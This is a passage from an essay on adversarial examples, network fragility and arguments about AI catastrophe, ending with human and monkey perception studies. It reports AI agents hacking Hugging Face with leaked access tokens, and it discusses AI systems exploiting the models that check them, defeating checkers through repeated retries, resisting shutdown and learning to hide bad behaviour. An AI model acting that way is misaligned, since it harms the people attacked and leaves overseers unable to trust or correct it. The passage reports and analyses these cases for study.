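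Harris then asked about sociopaths, and mentioned Hitler. Mitchell replied that a sociopath has some emotion and social life, and grew up much as other people do, but has some kind of deficit. Her reply seems to support Harris's case more than her own. If somebody can grow up among people, learn what they want and still not care, then an upbringing can teach common sense without supplying the motive to act on it. Mitchell conceded that a badly raised superintelligence could be an existential risk, but thought the possibility very distant.

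Mitchell could still say that most people who grow up in a society come to care about others. It is hard to know whether a machine would, because children are born with social drives that no machine inherits. Chatbots are a partial test. They learn a great deal about how people describe their wishes by predicting the next word, but Mitchell explains in The Yale Review that companies have to train them further to be friendly and to refuse dangerous requests. Chatbots therefore acquire the knowledge, or at least a good imitation of it, before the disposition to be helpful, and clever prompting can sometimes get around that disposition. Mitchell may not accept this as a counterexample, since she doubts that chatbots have humanlike understanding.

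### Marcus and Mitchell in 2025 and 2026

Marcus shares Mitchell's doubts about understanding, but they make him more alarmed. Brangham and Norris interviewed him for PBS in *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* on 31 August 2026, after hundreds of OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Agents are programs that carry out long tasks on their own. Marcus called the episode alarming and the agents "fundamentally not actually that smart". He said you can't expect them to understand an instruction not to harm people or steal credentials. They had become more powerful partly because engineers added loops that make them retry until they succeed, and he thought the risk grew with the number of agents.

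Marcus read out a line in which the system described its use of leaked access tokens as "arguably unauthorized". He concluded that OpenAI should have had another program watching for such lines. He wants safety standards that develop over time, and criminal liability for companies that ignore them and cause harm. The line also bears on the dispute between Russell and Brooks. Marcus thinks the system did not understand what it wrote, while Russell's reply to Brooks covers the possibility that it understood and had no reason to stop.

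In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, told readers not to worry about that scenario and complained that a constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" had made AI's real harms worse. He also defended Coxon against personal attacks and was glad to learn what people inside the companies were thinking. By 5 October Marcus was warning that AI would cost lives. Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, reports Marcus's view that letting companies police themselves, as the White House does, leaves infrastructure vulnerable.

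Marcus expects accidents because he doubts that neural networks understand, but those doubts don't explain why the accidents should stay well short of extinction. He needs a separate claim about how much harm the systems can do to support that conclusion.

Mitchell's recent statements are mostly about how people talk about AI. In a March interview with Riley (2026), *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, she praised Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist who had worried decades earlier that people would trust machines too much and give up control to them. She was frustrated that well-known people call AI systems sentient, devious and scheming, and that politicians make policy on that basis. Marcus said on PBS that such language is hard to avoid. Mitchell's own July 2025 column for *Science*, listed in her *Essays and Book Reviews*, has the headline "Why AI chatbots lie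 to us".

In her June 2026 essay she argues that the metaphors people use for AI affect how they want to regulate it. If they think of it as an agent that may go "rogue", with "a humanlike impetus for power", they will want strict measures such as limits on the computing power used for training. If they think of it as a tool, they may regulate it as they do medical devices or cars. She discusses the view that AI is a "normal technology", which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't imply that AI's effects will be small.

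Russell's point about the off switch answers this too, because a system could resist control without any humanlike appetite for power. Mitchell's essay appeared the month before the attack on Hugging Face. The attack fits her 2018 warning well, since OpenAI gave its agents a lot of autonomy and, according to Marcus, barely watched them. It fits less well with the essay's comparison of language models to libraries, because a library can't carry out an attack. The comparison with medical devices holds up better, because a regulator can demand evidence that a device is safe without first deciding whether it has motives.

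## The case that fragility makes catastrophe more likely

In 2013, fooling images showed that good results on ordinary tests can hide a serious flaw. This is a problem for anyone who demands evidence that an AI system is safe, and some people who fear a catastrophe base two arguments on it. The first is that a model can agree with people on every ordinary case but have learned a different concept, and the difference becomes dangerous when a powerful system pursues that concept. The second is that many plans for keeping AI safe use some AI systems to train or check others, and the checkers may be easy to fool.

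### A foothold for safety research

OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), a blog post by Goodfellow and five other researchers, made an early and more modest use of the images. Safety researchers mostly worried about machines much more intelligent than people, which didn't exist yet. Adversarial examples were a problem they could work on straight away, and Goodfellow and his co-authors thought this gave them "some traction on AI safety". They argued that even simple programs already behaved in ways their designers did not intend. This included programs that act as well as those that label. In one experiment, changes too faint for a person to notice made a program playing Pong move its paddle down instead of up.

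The post also describes how a defence can appear to work. The two best defences of the time, one of them adversarial training, partly worked by flattening the network's responses around its training examples, so that an attacker could no longer tell how to change an input to cause an error. Many of the errors remained, and adversarial examples made for a different network often still caused them. An engineer who tested only attacks made using the defended network itself would have thought the problem was largely solved.

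The researchers used the images as a small, testable example of the gap between what designers want and what they get. None of this was evidence that advanced AI would cause a catastrophe.

### The same answers from a different concept

David Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal, founded Evitable, a nonprofit that educates the public about AI risks. In a post on the forum LessWrong in April 2026, he listed reasons not to trust AI. He wrote it quickly because he had joined InkHaven, a programme whose participants published a post every day that month (Slime Mold Time Mold, *Links for April 2026*). In *Reflections on InkHaven* he says he mostly kept to an hour or two a day. He told a reader that he was annoyed by people who argue from behaviour alone that AI is more trustworthy than humans.

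Krueger argues that our sense of trust evolved for judging other people. Most people get nervous when they lie, and we have learned to notice. AI systems have no reason to show the same signs, and companies train them to sound human and win approval, so a trustworthy manner is weaker evidence of honesty in a machine. He thinks signs of competence are also less reliable in AI, and says that passing the bar exam is better evidence that a person can practise law than that an AI can. He says AI systems seem to have "alien concepts", and his main evidence is that adversarial inputs mislead them even when they otherwise seem to grasp a concept well.

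Mitchell similarly told Harris that she would know better when to trust AI if its failures were more like ours. Krueger's argument becomes more pressing as AI improves, because people will be more inclined to trust it as they would trust a person.

One reader asked whether these failures come from alien concepts or only from differences in how machines process their input, which might be easier to fix. Krueger called this a good point and said he knew of no research on the question in that form. The relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues gives some support to the first explanation. Gorton and Lewis's account of overlapping features supports the second, since a network could have an ordinary concept of a panda and still be easy to mislead. The images are therefore weaker evidence of alien concepts than Krueger suggests, but his conclusion about trust still holds, because it requires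 only that people can't predict where the system will go wrong.

In *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Davis (2024) explains how a network could learn a different concept from the one intended without anyone noticing, and how this could later matter a great deal. Engineers may think they have taught a network to recognise birds, he writes, when it has learned "a squiggly alien set in imagespace" that includes obvious non-birds and leaves out obvious birds. One of his examples is an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues, who trained a network to tell which of two concentric high-dimensional spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, a surface point came from. After a million training points, the network made no errors on 10 million samples. Yet its boundary was an ellipsoid, and most of the ellipsoid's axes ended inside the inner sphere or outside the outer one, so the network would assign some points on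 each sphere to the other.

The arithmetic shows how both things can be true. Suppose the network computes a score from a point's coordinates and answers "outer" when the score is above 1:

s = a₁x₁² + a₂x₂² + … + aₙxₙ²

Suppose there are 500 dimensions, and half the a's equal 1.2 and the other half 0.4 (invented figures). On the inner sphere, the squared coordinates add up to 1. A random point there spreads that total fairly evenly across the dimensions, so it scores about 0.8, with a typical deviation of only about 0.025. A random point on the outer sphere scores about 1.35. Random points are therefore almost never misclassified. But the inner point on the first axis, where a₁ = 1.2, scores 1.2, and the network misclassifies it as outer.

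If the score stands for how good a plan is, a program that searches the inner sphere for the highest-scoring plan will find a point like that one, although no random test would have found it.

Davis applies the same reasoning to AI systems that act. Judging nearly all ordinary actions correctly doesn't make a network safe to use for directing an enormous search, because the search will reach actions that are nothing like the ordinary ones. Mind (2017), in *On "Conditions for Goodhart's curse"*, had made the point more briefly. If an AI uses a neural network to estimate how good a situation is, and can change the situation to raise the estimate, it faces "the standard problem of adversarial examples".

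People who take the danger seriously disagree about whether engineers can remove these errors. Davis quotes a 2018 comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is well known for warning that AI could destroy humanity. Yudkowsky expected "weird squiggles" in anything that gradient descent produces, and thought that feasible amounts of extra computing power would not remove them. He still supported Goodfellow's efforts and recommended giving him $1 billion if he could use it. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, guessed that a network needs to be larger to classify every slightly altered picture correctly than to get most of them right, and that adversarial training would probably work with enough capacity and data.

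Davis cautiously leans towards Christiano, though he describes his own eyes as "inexpert". He was impressed by an adversarially trained digit network. When attackers had enough room to change its answers, the changes they found often made sense to people, such as deleting part of the loop of a 9 to turn it into a 7 or a 4. Aleksander Madry and colleagues, who trained the network, set up the problem like this:

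min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker picks the permitted change δ that maximizes the loss L, and the engineer picks the weights θ that keep that maximum loss small.

The formula requires someone to specify which changes are permitted and what the right label is after each change. This is easy for photographs, since a bird with faint speckles is still a bird. One commenter pointed out that nobody could list the permitted changes for a superintelligence acting on the whole world, or supply correct labels for situations that have never occurred. Engineers could ask people to judge each situation, but that is slow, and people may also make exploitable mistakes. Another commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* worried that if the first very powerful systems learn slightly wrong values, solving the problem ten years later may not help much.

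### Whether it takes an attacker

Early writing about AI risk held that human values are complex and fragile. If programmers forgot to include boredom, for instance, a powerful machine might fill the universe with endless repeats of one excellent experience. In 2019 the AI risk researcher Katja Grace doubted that every such error would be ruinous. She argued that programs that learn from examples seldom leave out something as basic as the nostrils on a face. She also thought the argument assumed a sudden takeover by a machine whose values nobody could change afterwards. If AI gained influence gradually, the outcome would depend on how fast people corrected it compared with how fast its influence grew. Corporations and political processes are already out of line with human values, and law and social pressure pull them back, although she admitted that even this was "pretty alarming".

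John Wentworth, a safety researcher, replied that nobody can call an error small without a way to measure distance, and that two things we consider close may be far apart in a network's internal representation. Rohin Shah, another researcher, answered that machine learning is good at learning such measures. He thought adversarial examples showed only that photo datasets contain too little information, and that a network that could also touch things, hear them and act on them should learn roughly our concept of a tree.

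Wentworth agreed that this might work for trees, but not for human values, and he wanted a way to verify the match. He said no engineer would build the world's largest bridge just because earlier bridges had stayed up. Shah said he was predicting what would happen, not offering a guarantee. They disagreed partly about whether a confident prediction is good enough when the stakes are this high.

Another reader of Grace's post thought Yudkowsky probably had Wentworth's point in mind when he brought up adversarial examples, but questioned the argument. An AI trying to do good according to its imperfect idea of good isn't searching for errors, as an attacker is. The reader suggested that only an attacker might ever find the strange cases, "in which case we are fine".

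An attacker and a strong optimizer look for different things. If a plan's true value is v and the model's error about it is e, the model scores the plan at v + e. The attacker looks for a plan with a large e and a small v, while the optimizer looks for the highest total. Suppose that among ordinary plans v goes up to 10 and e stays between −1 and 1. If some plan reaches 10, the best-scoring plan will have a v of at least 8. But if a wider search also reaches odd plans where e can be 50, a plan with v = 2 may score 52 and win. The optimizer then ends up with the kind of error an attacker would have chosen, without aiming for one. This happens only if the search can reach such plans and the errors there are large. Goodfellow's linear account gives some reason to expect large errors far from the training data.

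The same reader proposed finding the image that a network considers most catlike and checking whether it looks like a cat. The fooling images of 2014 come close to that test. Nguyen and colleagues were searching for images that AlexNet would classify with high confidence, not trying to trick it, and the search turned up stripes and grids. This is good evidence that a search can drift into a network's errors without anyone intending it. But the drift is not automatic, since the version of the search that mutated single pixels mostly failed on ImageNet. The algorithm was also free to produce any picture, while a machine acting in the world can only bring about situations that physics allows.

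Later arguments about faces depended on the same distinction. Optimists noted that image generators keep producing convincing faces as they improve. Pessimists answered that these programs are built to produce a typical face, not the picture that scores highest as a face. They said that someone who wants a really good essay can't use the most probable one, which may well be one word repeated, and so looks for the one that scores highest on quality. A system that imitates good examples is therefore much less likely to produce something that scores well without being good than a system that tries to beat them. Some planning programs let users increase the influence of the part that scores plans, and according to one participant the plans then score higher but become less realistic.

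Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, now rely more on the odd behaviour of chatbots. *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* claims that GPT-5 writes terrible prose that other language models find delightful. If so, the prose is a fairly close textual counterpart to the striped starfish, since it appeals to the models that judge it and not to people.

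*Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?*, a question on LessWrong, asks why a safety measure should have to withstand an enemy. One answer on the same page, aimed at people who object that no malicious agent is looking for weaknesses, was that the pressure comes from "the system itself" or from the training that produced it. Russell's point about forgotten variables shows that no malicious agent is necessary, but the word "adversary" makes the danger sound more universal than it is, because a system that searches only a little, among familiar options, puts very little pressure on its own mistakes.

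### Machines that check machines

Many AI safety researchers had assumed that systems would become harder to fool as they became more capable. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that worst-case performance may continue to lag behind average-case performance. His best guess was that an attacker with moderate resources could exploit every existing system that did anything non-trivial. Even programs that played Go better than any person had proved exploitable.

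This fragility matters because engineers plan to control powerful systems by using other systems to train or check them. For example, a helper might score the answers of the main system, the one that acts in the world, and training would reward high scores. Training will then tend to find any mistake that makes the helper score too high, just as the search in 2014 found stripes. Gleave notes that the "adversary" here could be a "relatively stupid optimization process", with no plan to deceive anyone.

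In ratings he called subjective, he put the risk as high when the helper's scores serve as the reward, and low to medium when the main system imitates human examples or a helper only audits a system without training it. Imitation is safer for the reason given in the argument about faces, but he thinks it can't take a system much beyond human ability.

A made-up calculation shows why a checker's good record may be poor protection. Suppose a checker wrongly approves one bad plan in 1,000. If a system submits a single bad plan, the chance of approval is 0.1%. If it submits 1,000 different ones, the chance that at least one gets through is

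1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%

After 5,000 attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is over 99%. Marcus said that OpenAI's agents had become more powerful partly because they retry until they succeed, and such retrying makes a small error rate dangerous. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that nobody notices hundreds of rejections in a row, so a company could reduce the risk a lot by counting rejections.

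Gleave worries most about helper systems. A main system with good aims that outsiders can sometimes trick "would not necessarily pose a danger", he writes, especially if it can improve itself and fix the weakness. He gave a 20% chance that researchers solve the robustness problem before AI becomes powerful enough to transform society, a 45% chance that they solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that nobody ever does. He would count the problem as solved even if someone could still cheat an AI out of an extra 10% in a trade, as long as nobody could exploit the systems to cause a catastrophe. He preferred to work on methods that stay safe even when some of their parts are easy to fool.

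One critic replied that a helper used in training doesn't have to withstand every attack. People can keep judging the main system's answers and correcting the helper while the main system learns, and the company ends up using the main system, not the helper. A helper that is easy to fool merely needs more corrections, and the number needed seemed to be falling as models grew. The critic also thought that a main system that exploited its helper would usually just be a worse product, which its makers would want to fix.

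Gleave conceded that human correction makes such failures more gradual. But he feared that teaching abilities that go beyond the human examples could require more corrections than people can provide. And if training rewarded bad behaviour for a while before anyone noticed, he wasn't sure whether later corrections would remove the behaviour or teach the system to hide it.

The critic acknowledged that this answer assumes the people doing the judging are hard to fool. In *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) gives a reason to worry about that assumption too. One of his largest medium-term fears is AI that manipulates particular people, for instance with video, sound and text generated for one person's brain.

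### Brittle and dangerous at once

People who fear an AI catastrophe say that AI is easily confused and also that it might outwit everyone. Whether these claims conflict depends on what is brittle in the AI and when it breaks.

A network can be both brittle and competent if "brittle" describes its worst case and "competent" its average, which was the original finding in 2013. In Davis's argument, the combination creates the danger. A weak planner with a slightly wrong idea of a good plan will stick to familiar plans, where the idea works well enough, and only a strong planner will reach the plans where it fails. In Gleave's argument, the two descriptions can even apply to separate systems, with a brittle one checking what a competent one does. Accidents of the sort that Marcus and Mitchell expect don't require much competence, since people only have to give a fragile system too much control.

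If "brittle" means that a system fails whenever conditions are unfamiliar, then the claim that neural networks are brittle conflicts with the fear that one could take control from humanity. A machine attempting a takeover would be in a situation unlike anything in its training, facing people trying to trick it. If it were as easy to mislead as the early image networks, they might well succeed. Someone who fears a takeover therefore has to explain why fragility would affect the machine's goals more than its abilities.

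Feedback partly explains how a system could be capable and still misunderstand what people want. If a system has a wrong idea of how bridges carry weight, a bridge will fall down, and the system or its makers can learn from that. But it may carry out a plan based on a wrong idea of what people want perfectly and get no sign that anything is wrong. However, feedback improves only the abilities that a system gets to practise, and taking over the world is hard to practise. Mitchell argued in 2019 that general intelligence and common sense come together, which would rule out such a system altogether.

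The people who are worried also disagree about what would go wrong. Russell's climate machine knows exactly what people want and ignores it, while Davis worries about a machine with the wrong idea of what people want. One system could have both faults if it got its goal from a flawed concept early in training and later learned to predict people's wishes accurately. But fooling images support only Davis's worry. If networks came to share human concepts completely, his argument would lose most of its force, but Russell's would be unaffected.

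Fragility is also evidence about how soon such machines will exist. Gleave grants that the weaknesses may mean current systems provide only "a facsimile of intelligence", in which case transformative AI is probably decades away and many of the problems may disappear before it arrives. He finds this plausible but is deeply uncertain about it. The same evidence can therefore lower a forecaster's estimate of the chance that very powerful AI arrives within some period, and raise their estimate of the chance that it goes catastrophically wrong if it does. Suppose a forecaster puts the first chance at 50% and the second at 10%, for an overall risk of 5%. After learning about fooling images, they might lower the first to 30% and raise the second to 20%, and the overall risk would rise to 6%. If they raised the second only to 15%, the overall risk would fall to 4.5%.

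## Whether people are fooled by the same images

The critics assume that an irrelevant change to an image does not mislead anyone who understands the concept it shows. Researchers can test this assumption on people, who understand pandas if anyone does. If people made the same mistakes as networks, the assumption would imply that people don't understand pandas either, and the critics would have to drop it.

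Goodfellow argued in 2015 that brains don't make these mistakes, and this claim can be tested. If our brains shared the flaw, images that fool many networks should look like optical illusions to us. The altered panda image doesn't fool us, but its perturbation came from a single network, and nobody had carefully measured how people respond to images that fool many networks.

### A very short look

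Goodfellow later helped run that experiment. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, made adversarial examples that misled ten networks at once, because such images are the most likely to mislead a new viewer too. They also used an extra layer in front of the networks to blur the outer parts of each picture, as the eye does.

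Thirty-eight people then saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random patterns, and pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". People make some mistakes after such a short look even on clean photographs, so small effects are easier to detect. A short look also limits feedback from later to earlier stages of human vision, and the networks in the experiment had no such feedback.

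The perturbation changed pixel values by up to 32 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, compared with about one step for the panda. These changes were visible, although people with time to look generally still saw the original object. To check that the perturbation did more than spoil the picture, the researchers also showed people the same perturbation flipped upside down. In some trials neither answer was right. For instance, people saw an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and had to choose between cat and dog.

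In those trials people picked the answer the perturbation favoured more than half the time, for all three pairs of classes (cat or dog, spider or snake, broccoli or cabbage). When the right answer was available, they made more mistakes on perturbed pictures than on clean ones. Counting each person once for each pair of classes they worked on, 69 of 91 did worse on perturbed pictures than on clean ones, and 61 of 91 did worse on perturbed pictures than on the upside-down version.

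*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that the perturbation raised the error rate of what appear to be the same 38 people by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the upside-down version. The images misled two networks 57% to 89% of the time, though neither had been used to make them. The upside-down version changed fewer than 1.5% of those networks' answers.

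When about 50 people sorted the pictures of cats and dogs with no time limit, they got 13.5% of the perturbed pictures wrong and 8.9% of the controls. Veerabadran and colleagues suspect that the perturbation sometimes covered the parts of the picture that tell a cat from a dog. That may explain part of the human effect, but it can't explain the aeroplane trials, where nothing in the original picture pointed to either answer.

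The result of Goodfellow's test was mixed. Images that fool many networks push people in the same direction, but weakly, and mostly when people barely have time to look. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations for why extra time helps. Feedback in the brain may make people harder to fool, or people may be just as easy to fool with different images, which nobody can find by attacking networks that lack feedback. The first explanation resembles Tsotsos's point about the elephant in the living room, that the network can't take a second look. If it is right, the critics can point to a real difference between people and networks, though one in wiring and not obviously in concepts.

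### Guessing the machine's answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether people could work out how a machine had labeled images that other researchers had made purely to fool machines. In most of the experiments, they told people that a machine had looked at each picture and sometimes gave surprising answers, and asked them to guess its answer.

Eight experiments with 1,800 people covered five sets of images, among them the stripes and static of Nguyen and colleagues, altered digits, photographs with a small noisy patch in one corner, and computer-generated objects with misleading textures. Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many people agreed with the machine more often than guessing would produce. In 2020 Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, went back to the data and calculated how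 often people agreed on average. The two measures look very different side by side:

| What people had to do | Agreement expected from guessing | Average agreement | People who beat guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between the machine's label for a patterned image and a random label | 50% | 74.2% | 98% |
| Choose between the machine's first and second choices for the same images | 50% | 61.6% | 91% |
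| Pick the machine's label for these images from 48 | 2.1% | 10.1% | 88% |
| Answer "What is this?" from the same 48 labels | 2.1% | 10.0% | 90% |
| Match a label to one of eight images of static | 12.5% | 29.0% | 81% |
| Guess which wrong digit the machine saw | 11.1% | 16.0% | 89% |
| Choose between two labels for photographs with a noisy patch | 50% | 73.5% | 87% |
| Choose between two labels for objects with altered textures | 50% | 59.6% | 83% |

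The row for picking the machine's label from 48 shows how both figures can be correct. Someone who guesses will match the machine on one image out of 48 on average. Zhou and Firestone therefore counted anyone who matched on two or more as beating chance, together with half of those who matched on exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues worked out how a group of blindfolded people would do:

share with two or more matches + half the share with one match ≈ 26.4% + 18.6% = 45%

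A score of 88% is well above 45%, so the people in the experiment weren't just guessing. But someone who matched the machine on two images counts as much toward that score as someone who matched it on all 48. None of the 335 people who chose from 48 labels agreed with the machine on even half of the images.

This result gives both sides some support. An average of 10% is about five times what guessing gives, so the images contain something people can use. But people still gave a different answer from AlexNet nine times out of ten, although AlexNet had labelled the same images with near-total confidence while choosing among 1,000 labels.

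### How the wrong answers decide the result

The choice of wrong answers, or foils, matters as much as the measure. One fooling image shows a glowing orange curve, which the network called a volcano. Suppose a person can tell only that the image shows something orange and glowing. If the foils are random, such as penguin, baseball and computer keyboard, the person will pick "volcano" every time. If the foils are lighter, missile and table lamp, all four answers fit equally well, and the person will be right only 25% of the time with the same information.

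Dujmović and colleagues ran this comparison on ten of the patterned images. People chose from four labels for each image, so guessing would match the machine's choice 25% of the time. When the researchers picked the other three labels at random, a hundred people agreed with the machine 49.8% of the time. Another hundred people agreed 28.5% of the time when the other labels shared a visible feature with the image.

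Zhou and Firestone had worried about this and tried to make the foils harder by using the machine's own second choice, such as "pretzel" against "bagel" for a round golden blob. Dujmović and colleagues reply that when a network gives its first choice over 99% confidence, its second choice may not be very tempting to a person. But they picked their own foils by eye, and hand-picked foils can lower agreement as easily as random ones raise it. A fairer measure is probably how the machine's label ranked when people could choose from all 48 labels. On average it was their ninth or tenth most popular answer, whereas guessing would put it around 24th or 25th.

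People's agreement with the network also depended on which images they saw. It was high for an image labelled "chainlink fence", which does look like one, but at or below chance for 21 of the 48 images. Nguyen and colleagues had made five images for each label, and the network was equally confident about all of them. For ten labels, Dujmović and colleagues asked people which of the five looked most and least like the object, then showed the best and worst matches to two new groups. Agreement was well above chance for the best matches and below chance for the worst. If the network's representation of a penguin overlapped with ours, the other penguin images should also have looked at least a little like penguins to us.

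In two more experiments, agreement fell to chance. People couldn't match static to digits when it came from attacks on a digit-reading network, or match labels to static that the researchers had made themselves with a standard attack on ImageNet networks. (In Zhou and Firestone's experiment with static, every one of the eight images had beaten chance, so one method of making static evidently left some visible trace of the object and the other did not.)

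Their last experiment comes closest to Goodfellow's test. They chose 20 images that at least nine of ten different networks labelled the same way. People agreed with the networks well above chance when the foils were random, but slightly less often than chance when the foils were tempting. Two randomly chosen networks gave the same label more than 90% of the time, while a network and a person did so about 10% of the time. Images that fool nearly every network can therefore fail to fool people, at least when the images are meaningless patterns.

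People can agree with a machine about such a pattern without being fooled by it. Somebody who picks "bagel" for a golden blob from a list of 48 words doesn't believe the blob is a bagel. The experiments therefore provide little evidence on whether people make the networks' mistakes. They are more relevant to the claim that networks use unhuman concepts, but the results there are mixed, because people can see some of the features behind the labels but would rarely settle on the same answer.

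### What a system knows and what a test lets it show

Firestone has suggested that people and machines may behave differently without differing in what they know. Veerabadran and colleagues refer to this as his distinction between performance and competence. Competence is the knowledge or ability a system has, and performance is what it does in a particular test. For example, a colour-blind person may know the number 7 but be unable to read it on a chart of coloured dots.

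Zhou and Firestone doubt that anybody could find the gibbon in the altered panda image, even with only two labels to choose from. But they think the reason may be that our eyes can't detect the change, which is often too small to alter any pixel that a monitor displays. The network receives the image as exact numbers rather than as light through an eye. On this view, people who still see a panda haven't resisted the attack, because their eyes never detected it.

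The distinction between looking like something and being it can also be used to defend the network. People can say that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking that it is one. A classifier can't make that distinction, because it must spread 100% of its confidence over a fixed list of labels that doesn't include "none of these". Perhaps the striped pattern is more like a starfish than like anything else on the list. When Nguyen and colleagues retrained an ImageNet network with an extra label for fooling images, its confidence in such images fell sharply, which fits this explanation.

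The limited list of labels doesn't explain why the network called a panda a gibbon, since "panda" was on the list. Dujmović and colleagues also doubt that the limits of human eyesight explain much. The same procedure produced some images that people could read and others that they couldn't, and it's hard to see why only the second kind would depend on invisible details. Other attacks change the colours of a photograph or turn the object to an unusual angle, and people see those changes but ignore them.

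A fair test has to put people and machines under similar constraints, as Elsayed and colleagues tried to do with the blurring layer and the short look. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, warn that researchers' human point of view can distort how they read the results. They also report that feedback might not be necessary for a visual reasoning task that others thought required it. That was a different kind of task, but the finding is a reason not to assume that feedback is what protects people from adversarial examples.

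### Tiny changes and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues dropped the time limit and used much smaller changes, of 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps out of 255. To keep the obvious content of a photograph from deciding the answer, they showed people two versions of it side by side and asked which was more like, say, a cat. They ran three experiments of this kind, each with about 390 people.

1. Both versions showed a cat. The researchers had altered one to look more like a cat to the networks and the other to look less like one.
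2. Both showed something else. They had altered one towards "cat" and given the other the same perturbation in mirror image.
3. Both again showed something else, such as an omelette, and they had altered one towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". They asked some questions about cats and others about trucks.

In the first experiment, people might simply have chosen the sharper picture, and in the second, the perturbation might have been easier to see than its mirror image. The third avoids both problems, because people gave different answers about the same pair of pictures depending on the question. Its weakness is that people were asked strange questions, such as which of two omelettes looks more like a cat.

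People followed the perturbation more often than chance in all three experiments, by about 3 to 7 percentage points on average. The effect grew with the size of the change, but it appeared even at 2 steps, which is only about twice the change to the panda. This is good evidence against the idea that such small changes have no effect beyond the eye.

At 2 steps, though, people in the third experiment chose the version that the perturbation favoured only 52% of the time. A network that had played no part in making the images chose it 85.3% of the time. One way to compare the two is to imagine a viewer who follows the perturbation on a fraction q of the trials and guesses on the rest:

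share of choices that follow the perturbation = q + (1 − q)/2

For people q comes to 4%, and for the network to about 71%. An effect as small as the human one takes a lot of data to detect. In 100 choices, a 52–48 split could easily be luck, and it takes roughly 2,500 choices to distinguish 52% from 50% reliably. Some people were probably also not paying attention, which would pull their choices towards an even split. Veerabadran and colleagues still worry that someone could use the effect to automatically alter pictures that millions of people see, perhaps to make a politician look less trustworthy, but they haven't shown that this is possible.

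In a separate check, people said what single altered pictures showed and made relatively few mistakes, even at 16 steps. Someone who finds one omelette very slightly more catlike than another, but knows that both are omelettes, hasn't made an error about cats. So the first premise survives these experiments, but they count against the view that the patterns networks use are invisible to people. People seem to pick up the same patterns and give them very little weight, which is arguably what someone with a good grasp of cats should do.

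The type of network made some difference. When people compared images made with two network designs, they more often preferred those made with self-attention, which lets any part of a picture directly influence any other. The perturbations in those images tended to follow the edges of objects, and people seem to notice changes to edges.

### Changes found by robust networks

All of these studies relied mainly on ordinary networks to find the perturbations. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used adversarially trained networks as well and got far larger effects. They showed 119 people altered photographs for 200 milliseconds each and asked them to choose among nine animals.

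The researchers measured the size of a change to a picture as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its 150,528 numbers. On that scale, two ordinary photographs are typically about 130 apart, and random changes of up to 30 hardly affect what people see. Changes of size 30 designed with an ordinary network hardly affected people either. But when the researchers designed them with an adversarially trained network, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original animal. When those changes were meant to make people see a particular animal, people named it 60% of the time, against about 11% from guessing. Showing people the pictures for longer, up to 800 milliseconds, made little difference.

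Gaziv and colleagues compare these changes to wormholes, short routes from almost any picture to a very different category. They also compared people with a second adversarially trained network that hadn't been used to design the changes, so the changes were made without access to the inner workings of either. The changes had to be about twice as large to fool people as often as they fooled this network. Far smaller changes fooled an ordinary network.

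Do these images fool people? A change of 30, spread evenly, moves every number by

30 / √150,528 ≈ 0.077

on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 20 of the 255 steps. That is some 20 times the change to the panda, and people can easily see it. If a network repaints a dog until it has a frog's eyes and skin, then "frog" may be a sensible answer. Elsayed and colleagues raised this problem for their own work, asking whether they had fooled anyone or had changed the right answer. For their images they could check what people said when they had plenty of time. That check doesn't help when people give the same answer however long they look.

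The frog is consistent with Bengio's version of the premise, since he claims only that people keep their answer when the high-level features stay in place. The experiment is more informative about the networks. They were adversarially trained on tiny changes, with no information about human vision, yet the changes that make them classify a dog as a frog mostly make sense to people.

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, tested how much altered images could change responses at 21 recording sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain's object-recognition system. They used a computer model of the sites to design the changes to the images. Over six days, they repeatedly showed the monkey the altered images, improved the model with the responses, and designed new changes. For each site, they divided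 the largest change in response they could cause by how much its response normally varies between photographs.

By this measure, the monkey's sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary network, but slightly more sensitive than units in adversarially trained networks. The monkey's true sensitivity can only be higher, because the model of its brain was imperfect. One site normally responded weakly to dogs. A change of about 2.5 on Gaziv and colleagues' scale, not much more than turning a single pixel from black to white (1.73), could make it respond to a dog as strongly as to its preferred kind of picture. With a change of 10, the sites tested this way fired at about 310 spikes a second on average, compared with 216 for their preferred pictures.

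Guo and colleagues showed that parts of a brain can have the kind of instability that people take as a sign of alien processing in a network. They didn't measure what the monkey thought it saw, so the result doesn't show that monkeys misread pictures. A perturbation they designed for one site needn't affect the others, and an animal that combines signals from many sites may still see a dog. Evidently, either seeing well doesn't require robust parts, or brains have some way of compensating for unstable ones.

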